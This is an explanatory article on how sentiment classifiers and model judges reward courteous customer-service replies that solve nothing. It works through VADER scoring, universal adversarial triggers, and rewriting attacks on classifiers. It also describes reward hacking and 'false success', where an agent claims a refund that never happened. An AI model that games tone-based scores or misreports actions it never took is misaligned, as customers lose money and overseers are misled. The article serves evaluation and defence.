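# Replies that score well with sentiment classifiers and model judges but leave the customer's problem unsolved

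## What the scores measure and what the customer needs

Companies have far more customer conversations by chat, email and phone than their managers can review. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) reports that human reviewers in contact centres typically check less than 5 percent of them. Software can score all of them, and two kinds of program are common. A sentiment classifier labels a text positive, negative or neutral, or gives it a number on that scale. A model judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade another system's output. Companies use these programs to score both human staff and AI agents, which are language models that talk to customers and can act in other software, for instance by ordering a refund. Both programs can give a high score to a reply that doesn't solve the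 customer's problem.

In an invented example, a shop charges a customer twice for one £40 order, and she writes to ask for the second £40 back. Two systems might answer her as follows.

Reply A: "I'm so sorry about this, and thank you for your patience. Your experience really matters to us. If there is anything else I can help with, please just ask."

Reply B: "We refunded the duplicate £40 charge today, 3 March. The reference number is 48213."

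Reply A is a polite non-answer, a courteous, positive reply that does nothing to solve the customer's problem. Nobody opens the payment system, and the customer is still £40 short. Reply B has no warmth, but it reports a real refund.

### What the scorers take in and put out

A sentiment classifier takes only text as input. Microsoft's *Transparency note for Sentiment Analysis* describes a typical one. It gives each sentence, and the document as a whole, three confidence scores between 0 and 1, for positive, neutral and negative, which add up to 1. By default, the highest score determines the label. The score measures the model's confidence in the label, not how strong the feeling is, so a text scored 0.98 positive is not necessarily warmer than one scored 0.80.

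A sentiment score depends on whose words are scored. Google Cloud's contact-centre product scores only the customer's turns, on a scale from -1 to 1, and labels a whole conversation positive from 0.5 upwards and negative from -0.5 downwards. Reply A therefore has no score of its own and affects the result only through what the customer writes next. If she writes "ok, thanks" because she takes the apology for a promise, the conversation looks better than it is. According to AWS's *Analyze conversations using conversational analytics in Connect Customer Contact Lens*, Amazon's product also reports customer sentiment, but managers can use its search tool to look up the average score for the agent's part of the conversation too. Reply A's courtesy raises that score directly.

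A model judge is more flexible. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) draw on their work at the bank Nubank to explain that the judge uses a rubric, a written set of criteria, to score or rank an output on qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. Since the rubric is in ordinary language, a company can include nearly any criterion, and the result can be a yes or no, a mark from 1 to 5, or a preference between two replies.

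Judges also differ in how much evidence they get. At the thin end are those that Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, describes, which see the customer's request and the final reply. At the other end, the judge in *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026) receives the company's instructions and policies, every turn of the conversation, and the log of tool calls, meaning the record of what the agent did in other software. It returns

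- a verdict on the task: success, failure, partial, appropriately transferred, or appropriately recognised as out of scope;
- a yes or no on whether the agent invented an action;
- five marks from 1 to 5, for workflow adherence, tool use, compliance with guardrails, communication quality and efficiency.

A fixed rule then turns these into a pass or a fail. The conversation passes if the task verdict is a success, an appropriate transfer or a correct out-of-scope finding, if workflow adherence is at least 4, and if there is no invented action. Communication quality has no place in the rule. Reply A could take a 5 for its wording and the conversation would still fail, provided the judge gets the task verdict right. (A pass here is slightly wider than a solved problem, since a customer whom the agent has correctly transferred may still be waiting for her money.)

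A reward is a number that a training procedure attaches to a system's output. Training then makes outputs with high rewards more likely. Any scorer can supply the number. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (Gao, Shen and colleagues at ByteDance, 2025) describes a customer-service model whose reward comes from a model judge that grades dialogue quality, policy compliance and tool calling. The judge also works through a checklist generated for each case, whose items carry positive or negative weights, and adds the results into a single figure.

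### Where companies use the scores

The most visible use of sentiment scores is in dashboards. Google Cloud shows managers each agent's average sentiment score across all conversations. AWS counts the customer's positive, neutral and negative turns, and can email a manager while a chat is turning negative so that the manager can step in. In these uses a person still decides how to act on the score, but the consequences can be serious. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues note that evaluation scores directly affect agents' pay and promotion. Microsoft advises against using sentiment scores to set employee bonuses automatically.

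Many dashboards blend several criteria into one figure, which then depends on how each criterion is weighted. AWS's *Amazon Connect Customer now supports points-based scoring in performance evaluations* (2026) gives an example scorecard with 40 points for resolving the customer's problem, 20 for compliance and 10 for a proper greeting. Suppose that both replies to the double charge comply with the rules but only Reply A opens with a proper greeting. Reply A then gets 30 points and Reply B gets 60. If the greeting were worth 40 points and resolution 10, Reply A would get 60 and Reply B 30. Managers choose these weights, so a scorecard can favour either reply without any error in the marking. Even the sensible weighting, with 40 points for resolution, depends on whoever scores resolution knowing whether the refund went through.

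Companies also use scores to choose between versions of a system. At Nubank, Gupta and colleagues ran candidate versions of an agent through real or simulated conversations, had model judges score the results, and used the scores to drop unpromising versions. A simulated customer is a language model that plays the customer in tests or training, and it may also rate the service afterwards. The remaining versions go to an A/B test, in which the company gives different versions to different groups of live customers and compares the outcomes. Choosing between versions can affect how replies read even without any training. A firm that tries ten versions and keeps the one with the warmest wording has selected, even if unintentionally, for replies like A.

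The score has its most direct effect during training, because there it changes the system without anyone having to read the reply. A reward that depends heavily on tone can push a system towards polite non-answers.

### Tone, satisfaction and resolution

Tone, satisfaction and resolution are easy to confuse. Tone is how the words sound, such as courteous or curt, warm or flat. A satisfaction rating scores how good the service felt, and it means little unless we know whether the rater was the customer, a reader of the transcript, a simulated customer or a model judge. Resolution means that the customer's problem is solved, whatever anyone says or feels about the conversation; the double charge, for example, is resolved once the £40 is back in the customer's account.

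Researchers who test agents need a version of resolution that a computer can check, usually called task success. A benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) can include a small database of orders and payments for the agent to work on, then compare the database's final state with the correct one. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which a run scores 1 if the states match and 0 if they do not, regardless of how polite the agent is.

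Tone does not reliably predict whether a reply solves the problem, as the two replies above show, or whether it satisfies the customer. The customer with the double charge may well give Reply B five stars despite its flat tone, because she wanted her money and got it. Warm words can also annoy customers. In a sample dialogue from *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), a customer asks about a late order and the assistant offers only sympathy. The customer's answer begins "Bro, don't just say 'sorry'". The model judge scores each turn on four dimensions, and it gives the sympathetic turn 100 for general fluency but 0 for handling the stage of the conversation, because the assistant gathered no information and did not move the case forward. The other two scores are 50 and 100. A plain average of the four would be 62.5, a middling score that hides the zero.

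A customer's satisfaction rating may not match whether her problem was solved. Many companies measure customer satisfaction (CSAT) with a survey straight after the conversation. Someone who has just received Reply A may believe that a refund is on its way and choose the top mark, then find nothing on her statement a week later. Another customer gets her £40 back on the fourth attempt and gives the lowest mark because she is angry about the first three. Both filled in the survey correctly, since the question was about how the service felt and not whether the problem was solved. How often ratings and task success disagree in practice has to be measured.

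Some business measures track resolution less closely than they appear to. Gupta and colleagues define the self-service rate as the fraction of support needs that automated channels resolve without passing the customer to a human. If a company in practice counts every conversation that ended without a transfer, whether or not the need was resolved, a customer who read Reply A and gave up counts the same as one who got her refund. Gupta and colleagues also point out that a company can usually raise its satisfaction figures at the expense of self-service, for example by sending hard cases and frustrated users straight to human staff. The AI agent's average then improves because the agent handles easier customers.

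### Misreading the text and measuring the wrong thing

A score can mislead because the scorer has misread the text. If a customer writes, "Charged twice for one order. That was awesome," a person would recognize a complaint, but a sentiment classifier may label it as praise. Microsoft uses almost the same phrase to show why sarcasm is hard to detect from text alone. It also notes that its classifier was trained on product and service reviews, so it is less reliable on other kinds of writing, and that the overall score is a simple aggregate of the sentence scores, regardless of which sentence matters most. A message with four courteous sentences and one refusing a refund could therefore score as positive, even though a human reader would give the refusal the most weight. These are errors in measuring sentiment itself, and better training data or more context can reduce them.

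Reply A is a different problem because the classifier labels it correctly. Its words are courteous and positive, and a careful human would choose the same label. The score misleads because it measures tone, while the company wanted to know about the refund. A more accurate sentiment classifier would label Reply A positive more reliably and would probably label Reply B neutral, so it would more consistently rank the reply that did nothing above the reply that paid the refund.

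A scorer's false positive rate is the share of bad outputs that it accepts as good. If a company treats "positive" as meaning "good reply", every polite non-answer labeled positive is a false positive, even though the label is correct about sentiment. A classifier that labels tone perfectly could still have a very high false positive rate for resolution, which published accuracy figures for sentiment don't measure.

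The fault in a model judge's score depends on the question in its rubric. A judge asked to rate empathy from 1 to 5 may be correct to give Reply A a 5, but empathy is the wrong thing to measure. A judge asked whether the reply solved the problem makes an error if it passes Reply A because of the apology. A tone edit, which changes a reply's wording but keeps its facts and actions the same, can show whether wording affects a judge. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues give the example of changing "I understand" to "I am so incredibly sorry to hear that". If a problem-solving score rises after such an edit, the judge is wrongly taking style into account. A rise in an empathy score would not be a fault, because that score is meant to measure empathy.

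A third reply, Reply C, would be worse than Reply A. It has exactly the same words as Reply B, including the reference number, but nobody made a refund. Advani calls this false success, a mismatch between what the agent claims to have completed and what the system's records contain. Reply A makes no such claim, and a scorer asked the right question can see from the text that it contains no refund. But a scorer that has only the text can't tell Reply C from Reply B. Mohammadi argues that a judge whose verdict depends only on the request and the reply has to treat two cases alike when both are identical, whatever actually happened. Someone or something has to check the records. The judge's instructions in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) include such a check, in which the judge raises a flag if the agent claimed a real-world action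 and no successful tool call came before it.

Tone and satisfaction ratings are both proxies for resolution, meaning measurable quantities that stand in for what someone actually wants. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) applies the term to rewards in general, since a reward that people write down or train is often only a stand-in for what the designer had in mind. Reward hacking is raising the score used to train or select a system without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, describe models that exploit shortcuts to gain reward and leave the intended task unsolved. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) first formally defined reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy "unhackable" only if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. Tone fails this test in the double-charge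 case, because switching from Reply B to Reply A makes the reply warmer but loses the customer her £40.

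## How wording moves a sentiment classifier

The amount of warm wording needed to move a sentiment score depends on how the classifier turns words into a number. Some classifiers add up ratings from a word list, so anyone can check the sum by hand. Others learn from labelled examples, and researchers have found which words move their scores mostly by attacking them. With both kinds, wording affects the score most directly when a company scores the agent's side of the conversation, because the system being scored also writes the words.

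### Word lists

*VADER* (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014) introduced a program of the same name that scores social media posts using a word list and five general rules about grammar and emphasis. The list has about 7,500 entries, including slang and emoticons, according to socius-org's *VADER*. Ten people rated each entry from −4 to 4, and the program uses the average. The ratings for "loved" range from 2 to 4 and average 2.9.

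To score a text, VADER looks up each word, adjusts some of the ratings under its rules and adds them all up. If the sum is s, the program reports

compound score = s / √(s² + 15)

which always lies between −1 and 1. t-redactyl (2017), in *Using VADER to handle sentiment analysis with social media text*, gives an example with two rated words, at 1.9 and 1.8. Their sum is 3.7, and 3.7 / √(13.69 + 15) comes to 0.69, which is the score VADER returned.

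VADER's rules adjust individual word ratings before adding them up. In the copy of VADER in NLTK, a Python language-processing toolkit, a booster word such as "very" strengthens its neighbour's rating by 0.293. *vader setup*, from a version for the R language, also lists constants of 0.733 for a word in capitals and −0.74 for negation. VADER multiplies a negated word's rating by the negation constant, which reverses its sign and weakens it by about a quarter, so "not" in front of a word rated 1.9 gives −1.41.

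The two replies to the double charge show how this affects customer service. Suppose the list rates "sorry" at −0.3, "thank" at 1.5, "help" at 1.7 and "please" at 1.3, treats "so" as a booster, and has no entry for any other word in either reply. Other ratings would change the totals but not how the score is calculated. With these ratings, Reply A's score adds up as follows.

| Words in Reply A | Added to s | s so far | Compound score so far |
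|---|---|---|---|
| "so sorry" | −0.593 | −0.593 | −0.15 |
| "thank" | 1.5 | 0.907 | 0.23 |
| "help" | 1.7 | 2.607 | 0.56 |
| "please" | 1.3 | 3.907 | 0.71 |

Reply B contains no rated word, so its sum and score are both 0. If the list rated "charge" at −1, the score would fall to −1 / √16, or −0.25, because the reply names the problem it fixed.

The apology is the only part of Reply A that lowers its score. Without "so sorry" the sum would be 4.5 and the score 0.76. Another word list, AFINN, also treats apologies as negative, and the copy at Apache rates "apology" and the forms of "apologise" at −1. A company that kept the templates that scored best on such lists would probably end up with plenty of thanks and offers of help, and fewer apologies.

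The list doesn't give higher scores to empty replies as such, either. If Reply B also thanked the customer and said "please ask if we can help", it would score 0.76, the same as Reply A without its apology, because mentioning the refund doesn't change the score. The negation rule only affects words that have a rating, so "We have refunded the charge" and "We have not refunded the charge" both score 0 under the assumed ratings. When the rule does apply, it can lower the score of a candid reply. "We can't help with this order" scores −0.31, while the offer of help at the end of Reply A raises its score.

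Some users of the VADER word list drop its rules altogether. GDELT Project's *VADER Sentiment Lexicon Now Available in GCAM* describes a system that ignores negation, boosting and word order and adds up the words' ratings, so "can't help" raises a reply's score as much as "can help".

The label a score gets depends on the cut-off. vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring* gives 0.5 and above as a typical threshold for "positive", which requires a sum of at least 2.24. *Tone Matters*, a set of slides on customer-support tweets, sets the threshold at 0.05, which requires a sum of only 0.19. "Thank you for your patience" scores 0.36, so it is neutral under the first threshold and positive under the second. Adding "please" raises the score to 0.59, which is positive under both.

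Because VADER adds ratings without dividing by the length of the text, polite words can also outweigh harsh content. A text with a sum of −4 scores −0.72. Adding five polite words rated 1.5 each raises the sum to 3.5 and the score to 0.67. The same five words add 7.5 to the sum of any text, whether it concerns a lost parcel or a blocked bank card. Additions to the sum have diminishing returns in the final score, though. Reply A written out twice would score 0.90, up from 0.71.

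Hutto and Gilbert report that VADER classifies the sentiment of tweets with an F1 of 0.96, against 0.84 for individual human raters. (F1 combines the share of texts assigned to a class that belong there with the share of texts in that class that the program finds.) But word lists like VADER's are expensive to make, as t-redactyl points out, so their makers don't update them often. If VADER scores a system's replies, a phrase that scores well this month will therefore score just as well next year.

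### Classifiers that learn from examples

Engineers make a fine-tuned neural classifier by taking a network that has already learned general patterns from a large body of text and training it further on examples that people have labelled positive, negative or neutral. The classifier has no list of ratings to inspect. It processes a reply in four steps.

1. The program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Refunded" might become "refund" and "ed".
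2. It replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers whose values come from training.
3. The layers of the network combine the embeddings, taking account of word order, into a single list of numbers that represents the whole reply.
4. A last layer turns this representation into a raw score z for each label, and a formula called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities: p(label) = e^z divided by the sum of e^z over all the labels.

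In an invented example, a flat reply has raw scores of 0.5 for positive, 1.0 for neutral and −1.0 for negative. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.35, 0.57 and 0.08, so the label is neutral. If adding a sentence of thanks raises only the positive raw score, by 1.5, the probabilities become 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04 (which sum to 1.01 because of rounding), and the label becomes positive. Unlike in VADER, the same sentence may have a different effect in another reply, because the layers in step 3 process all the tokens together.

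During training, the program compares the network's probabilities with the label a person chose. The loss for one example is −log p(correct label), which is near zero when the network gives the correct label a high probability and large when that probability is low. Training adjusts the network's numbers to lower the average loss. The network can use any word that helps predict the label, including one that merely tends to appear with it.

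Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, measures how strongly a word and a label go together:

PMI = log₂ [ P(word and label) / (P(word) × P(label)) ]

Suppose people labelled 500 of 1,000 support replies positive. The word "patience" occurs in 100 of the replies, and 90 of those are positive. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the word and the positive label is log₂(0.09 / (0.1 × 0.5)) = log₂(1.8), or about 0.85. It would be 0 if the word were equally common in positive replies and the rest. A classifier trained on these replies would probably learn to treat "patience" as a positive sign, even though the word describes a customer who is still waiting.

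In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) found strong evidence of such shortcuts in natural language inference, where a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. When they put "nobody" in front of sentences that did follow, one of their classifiers labelled 99.43 percent of them as contradictions. In the training data, "nobody" had the highest PMI of any word with that label. They then tried choosing words by high PMI alone, without the search. Adding "no" to the front of sentences that followed reduced the same classifier's accuracy on them to 2.26 percent, and adding "tv" reduced it to 1.45 percent. The word "tv" doesn't imply a contradiction, but it happened to appear often in the contradictory examples.

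The PMI analysis explained the errors in question answering less fully, and Wallace and colleagues did not run it on sentiment. So word-label association is a proven cause of errors in one task and a likely cause in the others.

*Tone Matters* shows another way a learned classifier can pick up faults. Its labels for the support tweets came from VADER, and the slides describe training a second classifier on those labels. High accuracy would mean that the second classifier agrees with VADER, including its mistakes, but not necessarily with people.

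### The search for universal triggers

Wallace and colleagues use the term "universal trigger" for a short sequence of tokens that pushes a classifier towards a chosen label, whatever text follows it. Most earlier attacks altered one text at a time. A universal trigger is more like a stock phrase, because anyone who knows it can add it to any text.

The search for one starts from an objective. Let t be the trigger, x an input text, f the classifier, ỹ the label that the attacker wants, and L the loss, which is low when the classifier gives ỹ a high probability. The attacker looks for

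t* = the t that minimises the average, over many texts x, of L(ỹ, f(t; x))

where "t; x" means the trigger followed by the text. To make a classifier label bad reviews as good, x ranges over negative reviews and ỹ is "positive".

Trying every possibility would take too long. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, a full test of just one position in the trigger would mean running the classifier 20,000 times on every review in the batch. Wallace and colleagues use a first-order approximation instead. They compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding of the current trigger word, which shows how the loss would change if each number in that embedding moved slightly. For every candidate word with embedding e′, they then estimate the change in loss from replacing the current word, whose embedding is e, as

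(e′ − e) · gradient

and look for the lowest value. Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers, that the current word is "the" at (0, 0), and that the gradient is (−2, 1). A swap to "comedy" at (1, 0.5) has an estimated effect of −2 + 0.5, or −1.5. A swap to "plot" at (0.5, 1) has an estimated effect of 0. "Comedy" is the better choice.

The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly, which is true only over short distances, and swapping one word for another can be a large change. So the search takes several of the best candidates, runs the classifier on a batch of reviews with each, and keeps those with the lowest actual loss. It starts with a dummy trigger such as "the the the", works through it from left to right, and repeats until the trigger stops changing. Wallace and colleagues restarted the search from different points and got similar losses each time, which they took to mean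 that a classifier has many effective triggers.

They also attacked sentiment classifiers trained on sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a standard dataset. They barred words that carry sentiment, since the search would otherwise return words like "amazing" and prove little. Against a small recurrent network, which processes text one word after another, the search for a negative trigger returned "zoning tapping fiennes". Putting those three words in front of positive reviews cut accuracy on them from 86.2 to 29.1 percent. The search for a positive trigger returned "comedy comedy blutarsky", which cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6 to 23.6 percent. "Comedy" is a neutral word for a genre, and Blutarsky is a character in the film comedy *Animal House*. Plausibly, both words had appeared alongside praise in the training reviews.

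The trigger's length matters, as length does with VADER. The attack on positive reviews cut accuracy to 46 percent with one trigger word and to 13 percent with ten. A stronger classifier built on ELMo, which adjusts each word's embedding to its context, held up better, but adding a four-character nonsense "word" still cut its accuracy on negative reviews from 90.1 to 52.2 percent.

### Triggers made of ordinary words

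Nobody would send a customer a trigger like "comedy comedy blutarsky", and a filter for rare words would catch it. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) report that the words in another trigger, "zoning tapping fiennes", have an average frequency of 14 in the SST data, compared with 6,700 for the words in normal reviews. They set out to find triggers that look more like English.

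Song and colleagues searched over the inputs of a text generator rather than over single words. The generator, trained on a large collection of English text, turns a random list of numbers into a phrase. They used the gradient to shift those numbers so that the phrase misled the classifier more, but kept them close to their starting values so that the phrase stayed readable. They repeated this from 256 starting points and ranked the resulting phrases by both the classifier's remaining accuracy and how improbable each phrase was according to GPT-2, an early language model.

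They also barred sentiment words. Their most effective trigger on negative reviews, "will deliver a deeply affected children from parents", lowered accuracy from 82.57 to 8.55 percent. The older method lowered it to 2.85 percent with a trigger of the same length, so the more natural wording made the attack slightly less effective. The three words "combined energy efficiency", which could appear in an ordinary advertisement for boilers, lowered accuracy to 19.96 percent.

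Human raters shown a trigger from each method picked the new one as more natural 78 percent of the time. When they saw a trigger and a review together, they judged the text natural in 44 percent of cases, compared with 23 percent for the older method and 83 percent for real reviews. The new triggers also worked on BERT, a larger pretrained model that was standard at the time, although Song and colleagues had built them against a recurrent network. BERT's accuracy on negative reviews fell by about 51 points from 91 percent, but its accuracy on positive reviews fell by only about 14 points.

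*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the original attack with Wallace and colleagues' published code and the same film reviews, so despite its date it is evidence about an older kind of classifier. It is still useful here because it allowed sentiment words, which brings it closer to what a courteous reply does. Adding various words to the front of every review lowered the classifier's accuracy on negative reviews from 89.3 percent to the following levels.

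| Words in front of each negative review | How Arockiaraj and colleagues chose them | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "vividly thought-provoking captivating" | Gradient search | 9.3% |
| "fearlessly captivating vulnerability" | Gradient search with filters for grammar and fluency | 12.1% |
| "captivates unforgettable sensual" | Random sampling, keeping the words with the greatest effect | 20.3% |
| "good, funny, comedy" | Most frequent words in positive reviews | 44.2% |
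| "positive positive" | By hand, from a few tries | 47.2% |

The bottom two rows matter more for customer service than the top one. A word count was enough to find "good, funny, comedy", without gradients or any access to the classifier. Even so, the classifier correctly labeled nearly nine in ten negative reviews without those three words and mislabeled more than half with them. An equivalent count for customer service would list the most common words in replies that a classifier labels positive, and "thank" and "happy" would probably be near the top.

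These cases are less clearly all errors than those with nonsense triggers. "Vividly thought-provoking captivating" is praise, and a person who saw it in front of a complaint about a film might call the combined text mixed. Wallace and colleagues barred such words for this reason.

Arockiaraj and colleagues also tried a defence. They attacked the classifier, added the triggers they found to its training examples with the correct labels, retrained it, and repeated the cycle 100 times. In the best version, accuracy on negative reviews with triggers in front rose from 3.0 to 48.8 percent, and ordinary accuracy rose slightly, from 82.5 to 83.9 percent. Despite this large gain, the retrained classifier still mislabelled about half of the attacked reviews.

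### Rewriting a text and testing for negation

Other attacks change the words already in a text. TextFooler, a program from around 2020, removes each word in turn to find which ones the label depends on most. It then replaces those with near-synonyms until the label flips, rejecting swaps that alter the grammar or meaning too much. CLARE, which Arockiaraj and colleagues describe, uses a language model to fill a masked position, which can replace a word, insert a new one or merge two into one. These attacks are similar to the tone edit, but a tone edit changes the warmth on purpose, while TextFooler is meant to preserve the sentiment.

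In *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019) trained a text generator to do the rewording. The generator could only submit texts to the classifier and receive the resulting labels. They first trained it on 5 million pairs of paraphrases, with some misspellings mixed in, so that it could reword a sentence in many ways. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for misleading the classifier and for staying close to the original in meaning and spelling.

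In each round the generator produces one version of the text by random sampling and another by always taking the most probable next word. The update depends on the difference between their rewards, so the generator moves towards wordings that score higher than its most probable one. Vijayaraghavan and Roy report high success rates against classifiers of film reviews and of news topics. Of these attacks, theirs is the most similar to a customer-service system trained on a classifier's scores. The main difference is that their reward penalises changes of meaning, which a reward based on tone alone would not do.

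Behavioural tests check for weaknesses without an attacker. In CheckList, a 2020 method that borrows from software testing, a tester uses templates to write many short sentences with known answers, then counts the failures for each ability. For negation, a template might produce "The agent was not helpful" and "I can't say the delivery was quick", both of which should be labelled negative. Other tests make an irrelevant change, such as a different customer name, and check that the label doesn't change. Contrast sets, also from 2020, are existing test examples that experts have edited slightly to change the correct label. "The refund arrived, as promised" might become "The refund never arrived, as usual". A classifier that relies on the word "refund" would give both sentences the same label and get one wrong.

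Such tests are worth running on a classifier that scores customers' messages, because a classifier that misses a "not" can score a complaint as praise. They help little with Reply A, since a classifier could pass every test in a well-made suite and still give that reply a top score.

### From film reviews to customer service

The percentages in these studies don't transfer to customer service. They come mostly from short extracts of film reviews with only two labels, where a single word can make up a tenth of the text. A service reply often contains a lot of neutral text, such as dates and reference numbers, and many commercial classifiers have a neutral label. A trigger like "comedy comedy blutarsky" also depends on what one network learned from one collection of reviews, and there is no reason to expect it to work on a classifier trained on support chats.

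The classifiers were also small by today's standards. Wallace, Song, Arockiaraj and their colleagues attacked recurrent networks and BERT, whereas a company in 2026 can use a large language model to label a message. The results from 2019 and 2020 don't show how often such a model mislabels a message because of a nonsense trigger or a missed negation. It may well do much better than the older classifiers did.

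One finding does carry over, which is that the effect depends little on a text's content. In the trigger experiments, the reviews stayed the same while a few added words changed the label. Ordinary praise was much weaker than an optimised trigger, but putting it in front of negative reviews still made the classifier mislabel more than half of them. Courtesies, like universal triggers, fit in front of any text. "Thank you for your patience" suits a missing parcel or a double charge, whether or not the reply fixes the problem. A system that gets its score from tone can therefore use the same few sentences for every customer.

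The usual defences do little against polite phrases. A filter for rare words or clumsy grammar catches "zoning tapping fiennes" but misses polite phrases, which are among the most common and fluent in customer service. Adversarial training works on attacked reviews because each one still has a correct label, "negative", for the classifier to learn from. But the classifier already gives Reply A the correct sentiment label. To train it to mark Reply A down, someone would have to label replies by whether the customer got her £40 back, and the result would no longer be a sentiment classifier.

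## What sentiment says about whether a customer was helped

A sentiment classifier could be useful to a company if customers' tone usually matched what happened to them. Customers may well sound annoyed if a refund never arrives, and may sound grateful if it does. A company that scores only the customer's side of a conversation relies on that match. Researchers have tested it mainly by comparing sentiment with the ratings customers gave afterwards. They have much less evidence on whether sentiment or ratings show that the customer's problem was solved.

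### Customers' tone and customers' ratings

Potteiger (2026), in *What sentiment analysis can't see*, analysed 70,450 support conversations from an online fundraising platform from November 2025 to April 2026, using GPT-5.4, a large language model, to assess each conversation with several separate prompts. One prompt asked for the sentiment of the customer's messages (positive, neutral or negative), another for an estimate of the customer's satisfaction from 1 to 5, and a third for whether the customer had reported a specific problem. The sentiment label therefore covers only the customer's messages, while the satisfaction estimate could also draw on the agent's. None of the prompts included the customer's own rating.

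Customers had rated 3,911 of the conversations, or 5.55 percent, from 1 to 5. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the satisfaction estimate and 0.36 with sentiment. (A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the conversations in the same order, and around 0 when the two orders are unrelated.) The interval for the difference runs from about 0.09 to 0.18, so the difference is probably not due to chance. The same model produced both measures, one when asked about satisfaction and the other when asked about tone, so an outdated classifier can't explain the difference either.

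Potteiger works at Dimension Labs and ran the labelling on the company's own platform. The firm has a commercial interest in the paper's conclusion that companies should look beyond sentiment dashboards to the kind of labels its platform produces.

The link was weaker in a study by Amazon researchers of socialbots, programs that chat with Alexa users. Kim, Levy and Liu (2020), in *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations*, scored users' words and tone of voice. In 952 conversations annotated by people, users' ratings had a correlation of 0.26 with how positive they sounded and 0.28 with how satisfied they sounded. With automatic scores on 6,308 conversations, the correlations fell to 0.19 and 0.17. When annotators guessed the user's rating directly, their guesses had a correlation of only 0.22 with the actual rating. The study is evidence of a weak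 link between sentiment and satisfaction, but not of any link between sentiment and resolution, because these users had no problem to solve and the survey asked how they felt about speaking with the socialbot again.

### Why 91 percent agreement can mislead

Potteiger also reduced each measure to favourable or unfavourable, counting customer ratings of 1 to 3 as unfavourable. The satisfaction estimate agreed with the customer 91 percent of the time, and sentiment agreed 74 percent of the time. But only 355 of the 3,911 ratings were unfavourable, so a program that called every conversation favourable would also agree with the customer 91 percent of the time.

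| Comparison with customers' ratings | Satisfaction estimate | Sentiment | Calling everything favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way agreement | 91% | 74% | 91% |
| Low ratings found | 31% | 30% | 0% |
| Flagged conversations that had a low rating | 51% | 29% | No flags |

Of the 355 customers who gave a low rating, the satisfaction estimate flagged about 110 and sentiment about 107, so each missed roughly seven in ten. The satisfaction estimate raised fewer false alarms, about 106 against about 260 for sentiment, which matters to a manager who has time to read only a few flagged conversations. Its 91 percent agreement is unimpressive because the 110 correct flags add hardly more agreement than the 106 false alarms remove.

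The reported 74 percent agreement for sentiment doesn't fit the other published figures. Sentiment flagged 30 percent of the conversations with low ratings and left 93 percent of the rest unflagged, which implies agreement of about 87 percent. The two-way comparison behind the 74 percent may treat neutral conversations differently. At 87 percent, sentiment would still do worse than labelling every conversation favourable, but by much less than the reported figure suggests.

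### Polite customers and unsolved problems

Both measures missed some unhappy customers who had stayed polite. Potteiger describes a real case similar to the double £40 charge, in which a donor wrote in because the platform had taken a donation twice. GPT-5.4 labelled the donor's tone neutral and estimated satisfaction at 4, but the donor gave a rating of 1 and commented, "I am getting no refund. A definite run around." Another customer whose tone the model labelled neutral also gave a 1 and wrote, "I didn't figure it out. I gave up". Potteiger picked these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common the pattern is.

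Customers reported a specific problem in about 53,900 of the 70,450 conversations. Their tone was negative in only a quarter of those and positive in 39 percent, so a manager who looked for problems only among negative conversations would miss most of them. But the problem flag records what the customer reported, and the study has no independent record of whether anyone fixed it. Some of these customers may sound positive because their problem was solved, for example by a refund.

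Potteiger reports that tone and estimated satisfaction disagree in 44 percent of conversations, but most of this disagreement is mild. In 24,749 conversations, or 35 percent of the total, the customer's tone was neutral and the model estimated satisfaction at 4 or 5. These results don't contradict each other, since a customer can ask a plain question about a receipt, get the answer and leave satisfied. Only 5,966 conversations, about 8 percent, combined a negative tone with an estimate of 4 or 5.

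Potteiger found that positive tone with low satisfaction, the combination most relevant to polite non-answers, was comparatively rare. This is somewhat reassuring for users of sentiment scores, but the same model assigned both the tone and satisfaction labels. If it tends to overestimate the satisfaction of courteous customers, as it did with the donor, it will undercount these cases.

### Ratings and solved problems

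Customers' own ratings are also a proxy for whether the problem was solved. In *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, Hong and Potteiger (2026), both at Dimension Labs, used GPT-4.1 to score 8,880 support chats and phone calls at a consumer-goods company over 30 days. The model estimated the customer's overall satisfaction from both sides of the conversation. It also separately scored the agent's handling (from the agent's words alone), the outcome, the product and the customer's effort.

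Across 385 sessions, the overall estimate correlated at 0.65 with the rating customers gave in the chat. Hong and Potteiger also report a correlation of 0.914 after removing every session in which the estimate and the rating differed by two points or more. Removing those sessions was bound to raise the correlation, and they acknowledge that it doesn't validate the method.

They also read the transcripts of 83 sessions in which the model's estimate differed greatly from the customer's rating. The estimate was too high in 39 of them, and in 23 of those the assistant had been fluent and courteous throughout but had left the customer's task at least partly undone. For example, one customer asked where to buy a 1.8 kg pack of a product, and the assistant kept offering general guidance. The model estimated a rating of 4, but the customer gave a 1. The model read both sides of the conversation,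 and the assistant's polish raised its estimate. A score based only on the customer's words would not have this weakness, although it would have others.

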